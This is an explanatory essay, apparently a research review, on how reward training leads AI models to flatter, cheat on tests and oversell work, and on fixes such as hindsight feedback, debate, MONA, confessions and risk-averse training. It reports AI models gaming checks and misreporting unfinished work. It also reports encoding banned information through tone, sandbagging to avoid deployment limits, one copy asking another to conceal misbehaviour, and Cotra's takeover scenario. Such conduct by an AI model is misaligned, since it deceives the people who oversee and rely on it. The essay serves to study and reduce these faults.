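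His evidence for this is indirect. The reviewers he saw being fooled were checking finished work, not supplying rewards during training, and he couldn't inspect how Anthropic had graded its models. Since write-ups can fool a model reviewer, they could plausibly fool a model grader too, but his evidence doesn't show how often this happened.

The formula applies to a human evaluator, a grading model and a program, which differ only in their values of v and f. Replacing people with models doesn't fully remove human taste from the reward. A grading model that was itself trained on human preferences may favour the same confident and agreeable answers as the people who rated its answers.

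### Telling the causes apart

Human ratings, flawed automatic checks, model graders and a lack of ability should each leave a different pattern of faults.

| Possible cause | Faults it should produce | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Flattery and persuasive wrong answers | The chat experiments and the GPT-4o update |
| Flawed automatic checks | Cheating on tests, mainly in programming | Controlled training by Beigi and colleagues, and by Jose and Stastny |
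| Model graders | Impressive accounts of incomplete work, mainly where no program can check it | Greenblatt's experience |
| Lack of ability | Errors that make the work look worse about as often as better | Fewer unfinished tasks in models that can keep more text in view |

The clearest evidence that cheating doesn't require human ratings comes from experiments at the UK AI Security Institute. Two of the four models, from the Olmo family, had learned to follow instructions only by imitating examples, with no training on preferences. Both learned to cheat when a flawed check rewarded it. The study by Jose and Stastny can't rule out a contribution from human feedback, because Llama 3.3 had already been through RLHF.

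Beigi and colleagues provide the best evidence that lack of ability is not a complete explanation. Their model wrote working programs about half the time before its real success rate collapsed, so it stopped finding correct solutions that it had been able to find earlier. Greenblatt's observations also support this. An agent that simply made mistakes should sometimes underrate its own work, but he almost never saw model output suggesting that the work might be poor. When models did fail, they tended to attribute the failure to causes outside their control.

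He also found that models usually admitted an omission as soon as he asked about it directly. This suggests the information was available to them when they wrote the misleading report. The test isn't conclusive, because a direct question may prompt a check the model hadn't made before. It may also hint that something is wrong. When Greenblatt asked a model to look for issues, it kept asking him where the issue was, although there wasn't one.

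Limited ability still explains part of the problem. Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5, and Greenblatt attributes most of this improvement to a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) five times as large. He is also unsure whether some faults, such as a reluctance to test a program from end to end, come from bad incentives or from poor judgement about software.

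Even the company that trained a model has difficulty tracing a particular fault to its source. Anthropic investigated four security incidents involving its models and found no single root cause. The biased reasoning that contributed to the incidents hadn't become more common during reinforcement learning.

Human feedback is thus a proven source of flattery and a possible source of overselling, but cheating can arise without it. Flawed checks have the strongest experimental support as a cause of cheating in programming. Model graders might explain the faults that matter most to a business that relies on an agent's reports, such as silently skipping work, but the case for this rests on a plausible mechanism and one careful user's experience.

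### Whether current models are already well aligned

Many people, especially at AI companies, think that current models genuinely try to do what their developers and users want, and there is a good case for this view. According to Anthropic's system card, Opus 5 follows its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, particularly closely. In its monitoring, the company found that the model rarely tried to get around restrictions, and did so to complete the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. Greenblatt also sees no sign of coherent hostile goals or intentional sabotage in the behaviour he describes. He suspects it comes from a jumble of habits that earned rewards in training.

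The two sides therefore disagree less about what the models do than about which uses should count. An average over millions of ordinary requests can look excellent while a few long, hard jobs go badly. Greenblatt also argues that faults appear mostly near the limit of a model's ability, and this limit moves as models improve. A company that repeats the same tests on each new model will see better results, even if users have moved on to harder work and find the same faults there. A shop can't conclude much about its refund agent from either kind of use. Refunds are easier than Greenblatt's research projects, but nobody is watching the agent as they would in an ordinary chat.

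Some of the faults may also disappear because they cost AI companies money. In April 2026, Greenblatt saw about a 70% chance that within a year developers would have greatly reduced the behaviour he describes, or that it would at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models. He saw about a 45% chance that it would disappear almost completely. Both forecasts are for tasks that are as hard for future models as his were for the models he used. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 makes fewer false claims of completion, which is consistent with the forecasts, but Anthropic developed the model and the result comes from its own tests.

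Commercial pressure works best on faults that customers notice. A shop will discover a missing refund when the buyer complains, and it can tell the developer what went wrong, but a company that commissions a weak market report may never learn that it is weak. Greenblatt therefore thinks similar faults will very likely persist in work where experts disagree, no program can check the result, and judging an answer is almost as hard as producing one.

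### Cotra's argument about managing evaluators

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made a stronger argument against human feedback. She considers a very capable model that developers train with human feedback on a wide variety of tasks. As Greenblatt summarises it, the model learns to pursue quality as people measure it, rather than actual quality. It may eventually use force to secure its reward and stop people from taking back control.

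When tasks vary, predicting what evaluators will approve can earn higher ratings than following a fixed habit. Suppose evaluators misjudge one task in twenty, but in a different way each time. A fixed habit, such as writing longer answers, exploits only some of these mistakes, while a model that works out what each evaluator will approve can exploit all of them. It gets the same ratings as a consistently honest model on the other nineteen tasks and a higher rating on the twentieth, so training favours it. Punishing the deceptions that evaluators catch doesn't remove this advantage, because a model that predicts which ones they will miss avoids the punishment.

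Beigi and colleagues' results support one step of this argument. Their models learned to predict what an evaluator would accept, and found new loopholes when the old ones closed. But those models worked only on programming problems, with an automatic evaluator. The experiment doesn't show that a model would apply the same skill across many kinds of work, let alone that it would seize control to protect its rewards. The uneven spread of misbehaviour in the UK study also suggests that current models don't reliably turn a learned cheat into a general aim. Cotra's conclusion covers only the case where developers take no specific countermeasures.

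Greenblatt thinks that efforts to fix overselling could make this danger worse. Companies may start to train agents on real customers' work, where the reward could depend on whether anyone ever notices a fault. This would penalise the clumsy deceptions that customers complain about, but it could also teach agents to consider people's reactions over a much longer period and to prefer deceptions that nobody discovers.

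METR has a similar concern about how to interpret future improvements. It was partly reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating, which suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. But the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a later model shows far fewer faults, it may be better behaved or better at hiding them. METR says ordinary pre-release testing can't establish which is true, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

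## Which changes to training narrow the gap?

Developers can change when evaluators judge the work, what help evaluators get, how much of the work one reward covers, whether honest reporting earns its own reward, and how heavily bad runs count. Each change targets a different fault. Two other options have narrower uses, because verifiable rewards require a program that can check the whole task, and correcting for an evaluator's ignorance requires knowing what the evaluator believes.

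### Judging after the consequences are known

The shopping assistant learned to invent product features because its evaluator rated each conversation before learning how the purchase turned out. Liang and colleagues tested a remedy called hindsight simulation. The customer talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy. A language model then simulates the result, such as whether the television has the screen the customer needed, and the evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing that result. Because the result is simulated, no real customer has to make a bad purchase.

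An evaluator who rates immediately has to predict the outcome, and the assistant's words influence that prediction. Suppose a customer needs an 8K screen and the product table doesn't list a television's resolution. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the assistant claims that the screen is 8K, the customer buys the television and expects a value of 1. If the assistant admits it doesn't know, she buys nothing and expects 0, so an immediate rating favours the claim.

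With hindsight, the score depends on the simulator's estimate of the chance that the screen is 8K. At 30%, the claim scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and the admission scores higher. The estimate can be wrong, and at 60% the claim would score higher again. But developers can keep the conversation out of the simulator's input, so the assistant can't raise the estimate by sounding more convincing, as it can raise a customer's hopes.

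In a test with 200 people, some used a small Llama 3 model trained on immediate feedback and others used a version trained with hindsight.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

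A company comparing the two models by satisfaction at the end of the chat would have seen almost no difference. The model trained with hindsight also did somewhat better on general tests of hallucination and sycophancy, although its training covered only shopping.

In this simple test, participants chose from a few set questions and read answers generated in advance, and a language model had supplied the training feedback. Only participants who bought the product learned whether it met their needs. If evaluators in training had the same limited view, they could miss the harm done by an assistant that talks customers out of good purchases. A refund agent would also need a simulator that could predict events weeks ahead, such as a customer disputing a payment. Liang and colleagues accept that long, multi-stage processes will need more adaptive simulation.

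### Helping evaluators find errors

Hindsight works only if the fault shows up in the outcome that evaluators see. A flawed program may run for months before it fails, so evaluators also need help finding faults in the work itself. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used RLHF to train models, called critics, to comment on problems in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

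But the critics sometimes invented bugs. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

A critic that invents faults weakens training as well as wasting time. Suppose approval earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0. If evaluators approve a share g of correct outputs and a share f of wrong ones, a correct output earns g − f more on average. Say the critic's comments reduce f from 50% to 20% but also reduce g from 95% to 60%. The average reward advantage of a correct output then falls from 0.45 to 0.40, although evaluators catch far more errors. For this reason, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) counts approved wrong answers separately from rejected correct ones.

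Debate is a way to expose an AI helper's mistakes. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 10 obscure scientific and technological topics, with 507 people across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three arguments of up to 100 words. People chose one of two statements before reading the debate and again afterwards, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser assigned to either the true or the false statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

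The people who read debates began with lower accuracy, so they had more room to improve. Even afterwards, they chose the wrong statement 42% of the time. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

When language models judged the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may be due to chance. These results matter because developers often use models to grade work in training.

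Training with debate may help even when the judge is a weak model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems. The model acted both as the generator, which solved a problem, and as the critic, which looked for faults in the solution. A smaller model then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six votes favoured the generator, it earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

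Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the 72.6% peak and the 77.3% reached by training on the known answers. The stability is more useful than the two extra points, since a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

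The critic could fool the judge too. In early trials with no word limit, its comments grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, which also stopped the critic from fully explaining complicated faults. They think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Their results also come only from mathematics, where the judge assessed a single final answer rather than a night's worth of actions.

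AI help can mislead people most on the cases where human judgment is most needed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a system that sends people the factual claims on which an AI rater is less confident. On those claims, the AI assistant was significantly less accurate than the people it was meant to help. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives an example of AI help misleading people. Three people without help all answered a question about a director correctly. Three others had help from an AI model, which gave each a different starting fact, and they reached three different wrong answers. The researchers picked this example for its large effect, so it doesn't show how often help goes wrong.

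### Rewarding the whole interaction

Better evaluators may still rate one reply at a time, which puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score each possible reply by how the conversation is likely to continue. A second language model plays a user with a hidden goal and answers the reply, and the two models continue for a few turns. The score for the conversation is

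task result − cost of the text to read and write + rating for interactivity

The reward for the original reply is this score averaged over several simulated conversations. Suppose a user asks for a document that could take either of two forms, and a correct result scores 1. Guessing has a 60% chance of success, so its average reward is 0.6. Asking first leads to the right result but has a 0.1 penalty for the extra reading, so its reward is 0.9.

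Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model this way and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. They report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance. In programming, for example, the pass rate rose from 11% to 13%. In a study of 201 people writing documents, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced writing time by 10.4% compared with the original model.

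After training, the model asked for clarification on 52.8% of a separate set of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%, but also on 27.7% of the clear questions, up from 9.6%. If one request in ten is ambiguous, the trained model would ask about 30 of every 100 requests, compared with 10 before training. Roughly five in six of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary, about the same share as before.

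Some of this may come from the reward itself, which gives credit for interactivity as well as the result. The simulated user also answers at once, so the model doesn't learn that a question asked at 3 a.m. can hold up the work for hours. A developer could teach this by simulating a user who is away until morning.

### Approving each step before its outcome is known

Rewarding longer stretches of work also gives an agent more opportunities to cheat, because an early action can make a later reward easier to earn. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Google DeepMind's Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead train the agent one step at a time, using only each action's immediate reward, if any, and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action is likely to be in the longer term. The overseer makes this judgement before the action's consequences are known.

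In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A grader checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for correctness. If the program passes half of the thorough tests, the total reward is 1.4. If it passes all of the trivial ones, the total is 1.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the whole total, so it teaches the model to write trivial tests. MONA credits that step with only the 0.9 in both cases, so the model gains no reward by writing easier tests.

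As this reasoning predicts, the model with ordinary training earned more reward, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan using only its summary. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would improve the score. Ordinary training, but not MONA, taught the model to hint at nationality through its tone, for example by describing identical finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English rather than Welsh.

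An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The move looked like a blunder to top players at first, and its brilliance became clear only after the game ended. MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating in a single step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that just returns the answers its tests expect. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they consider the potential harm from those systems limited.

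Farquhar and colleagues also warn that judging a model's work by its outcomes can bring the cheating back. When they based approval of each loan summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading it, the hidden hints returned. They see this as a danger of hindsight feedback, including Liang and colleagues' method.

The objection applies to some outcomes more than others. An assistant's words can change what a customer does next, but they can't change whether a television has an 8K screen, so they can't corrupt that part of the simulation. If a developer rewards a refund agent for causing few complaints, the agent could learn to replace the complaints address in its messages with one that nobody reads, which would look like excellent service in hindsight. An overseer who saw the change beforehand would have no reason to approve it. Hindsight is therefore safest when it reveals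 facts the agent can't influence, while advance approval suits steps whose purpose a person can understand.

### Rewarding an honest account separately

Hindsight, debate and advance approval all depend on someone judging the work well. The agent often has more information about what it did than the grader does. But if the grader is more likely to approve work that hides a failure, a single reward for the whole output discourages the agent from reporting one.

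OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from the answer. After answering, the model receives an instruction to write a report, which OpenAI calls a confession. The report lists the instructions the model should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty and completeness. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a failure doesn't reduce that reward.

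Separation removes the penalty for honesty, but training must also reward the truth more than a convincing denial. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that a true confession is usually easier to prove than a false denial. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward. The model can support an honest confession by pointing to the line of code that fooled the tests. If the confession judge would accept 50% of false denials and 90% of honest confessions, admitting the cheat earns more. If the judge accepted 95% of false denials, training would favour lying in the confession too.

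OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. By OpenAI's definition, this appears to be a share of all cases, not just those where the model broke an instruction. The model would therefore have concealed about 9% of its failures if it broke instructions in half of all cases, and 22% if it did so in a fifth.

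Another experiment used a weak judge to reward both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words, and the judge accepted the false count. But the model's confessions became more accurate during training, until it admitted nearly all of these failures. Even a poor judge could recognise an honest confession, because checking one admitted miscount is much easier than checking every sentence.

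Most of the remaining misses happened when the model misunderstood the instructions or didn't realise it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues found that training generally made models more likely to connect bad behaviour with a broken instruction, but results seemed to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't admit doing so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. Confessions may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. A model's written reasoning can reveal these, and it was more useful to a monitor than the confession on many of Barak and colleagues' tests.

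This method comes closest to addressing the fault that Greenblatt found in long jobs, where agents concealed omissions but usually admitted them when he asked directly. Requiring a confession makes that question routine, but it doesn't prevent the omission, and somebody still has to act on the report. A shop could ask for the confession before paying any refunds and have its payment system hold each one that the agent has doubts about. The developer would have to avoid using confessions to penalise the agent's work in later training, because that would give the agent a reason to hide failures again.

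*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a separate set of weights, which stays switched off while the main model works, so training the reporter can't change the main model's behaviour. OpenAI trains the same weights to do the main task and to confess, so teaching the model to confess could in principle make it worse at the main task.

### Training for the worst runs

Even with an accurate reward, ordinary training maximises the average and may accept a rare disaster in return for many small gains. An alternative is to maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst share of outcomes. A developer first chooses that share, α. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines value at risk, the cut-off for the worst share, as

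VaR_α(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α

where Z is the outcome. With ten equally likely runs and α = 20%, CVaR is the average of the two worst. When α is 100%, it is the ordinary average.

Suppose a shop tests two agents for ten nights each. The fast agent saves $100 on nine nights and loses $400 on the other. The careful agent saves $50 on eight nights and $20 on the other two.

| | Fast agent | Careful agent |
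|---|---|---|
| Average | $50 | $44 |
| Value at risk, α = 20% | $100 | $20 |
| CVaR, α = 20% | −$150 | $20 |

The fast agent has the better average and the better value at risk, which depends only on the second-worst night and therefore doesn't reflect the $400 loss. The careful agent has the better CVaR, and would for any α below 88%.

Developers can use the same idea to reward consistency. If a developer runs each task five times and counts only the worst result, an agent that always fails the same tenth of tasks scores higher than one that fails a tenth of its runs at random.

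Researchers have applied CVaR to language models. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to optimise it, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* describes a version of RLHF that maximises the average reward of the worst responses. Both papers deal with written responses, and evidence from agents that use tools is hard to find, so the case for training a refund agent this way rests mainly on the mathematics.

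This training is difficult partly because bad outcomes are rare. If a disaster happens once in 10,000 runs, a batch of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing one. In the simplest form of this training, the model also learns only from the worst runs, so with α = 5%, 95% of runs go unused.

CVaR also uses whatever reward the developer supplies, so if that reward comes from human approval, the "worst" runs are the ones that look worst. In the CUDA example from Lang and colleagues, half the installations fail. An evaluator who is 50% suspicious scores a visible failure at −4 and a hidden one at −2. Hiding failures raises the average score by one point across all runs, but by two points in the worst half. Risk-averse training on approval could make concealment more attractive, so developers need to improve the reward before training an agent to avoid low scores.

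### Letting AI agents search for the fixes

Choosing and testing changes like these takes researchers a long time. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a paper from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, reports on AI agents that do some of this work. The team gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce. Approval can encourage several of these: sycophancy, deception, reward hacking, unsupported claims, and confident answers that conceal uncertainty.

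For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes and used the score to choose the next attempt. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or use the test data. A check also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

The best methods reduced all ten faults on tests the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But in two runs on sycophancy with the full set of tools, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

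The agents cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. The researchers excluded these attempts from the results.

The study therefore reduced some of these faults, but only where researchers already had a good test for them. Chen and colleagues note that harder faults may appear only in agent work lasting several days, where each experiment takes much longer. They also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further reinforcement learning, which could teach the model to cheat again.

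*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) also warns that when research is hard to check, AI agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers confident in a fix that doesn't work. The models Greenblatt used as reviewers made a similar mistake when they believed misleading reports about unfinished jobs.

The evidence for each change varies in both strength and relevance to unattended work.

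| Change | Failure it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after simulated consequences | Claims that please people before they learn the result | Moderate: a large effect in a study of 200 people, but with a small model and a simple shopping task |
| Critics and debate | Errors that evaluators miss | Mixed: critics find real bugs and debate helps people, but helpers can mislead, and the training result covers only mathematics |
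| Rewards for the whole interaction | Guessing when a question would lead to a better result | Moderate for chat, where models ask more but also ask needlessly; weak for unattended work |
| Approval of each step before its outcome | Cheating that takes several steps | Early: clear results in three artificial settings, at a cost in performance |
| A separate reward for honesty | Concealed failures and false reports | Promising but early: tests on a large model by its own developer |
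| Maximising the worst outcomes | Rare, costly failures and inconsistent results | Weak for agents: the mathematics is sound, but the studies concern written responses |
| Automated search for training methods | Known faults that a test can measure | Moderate on short tests; unknown for work lasting days |
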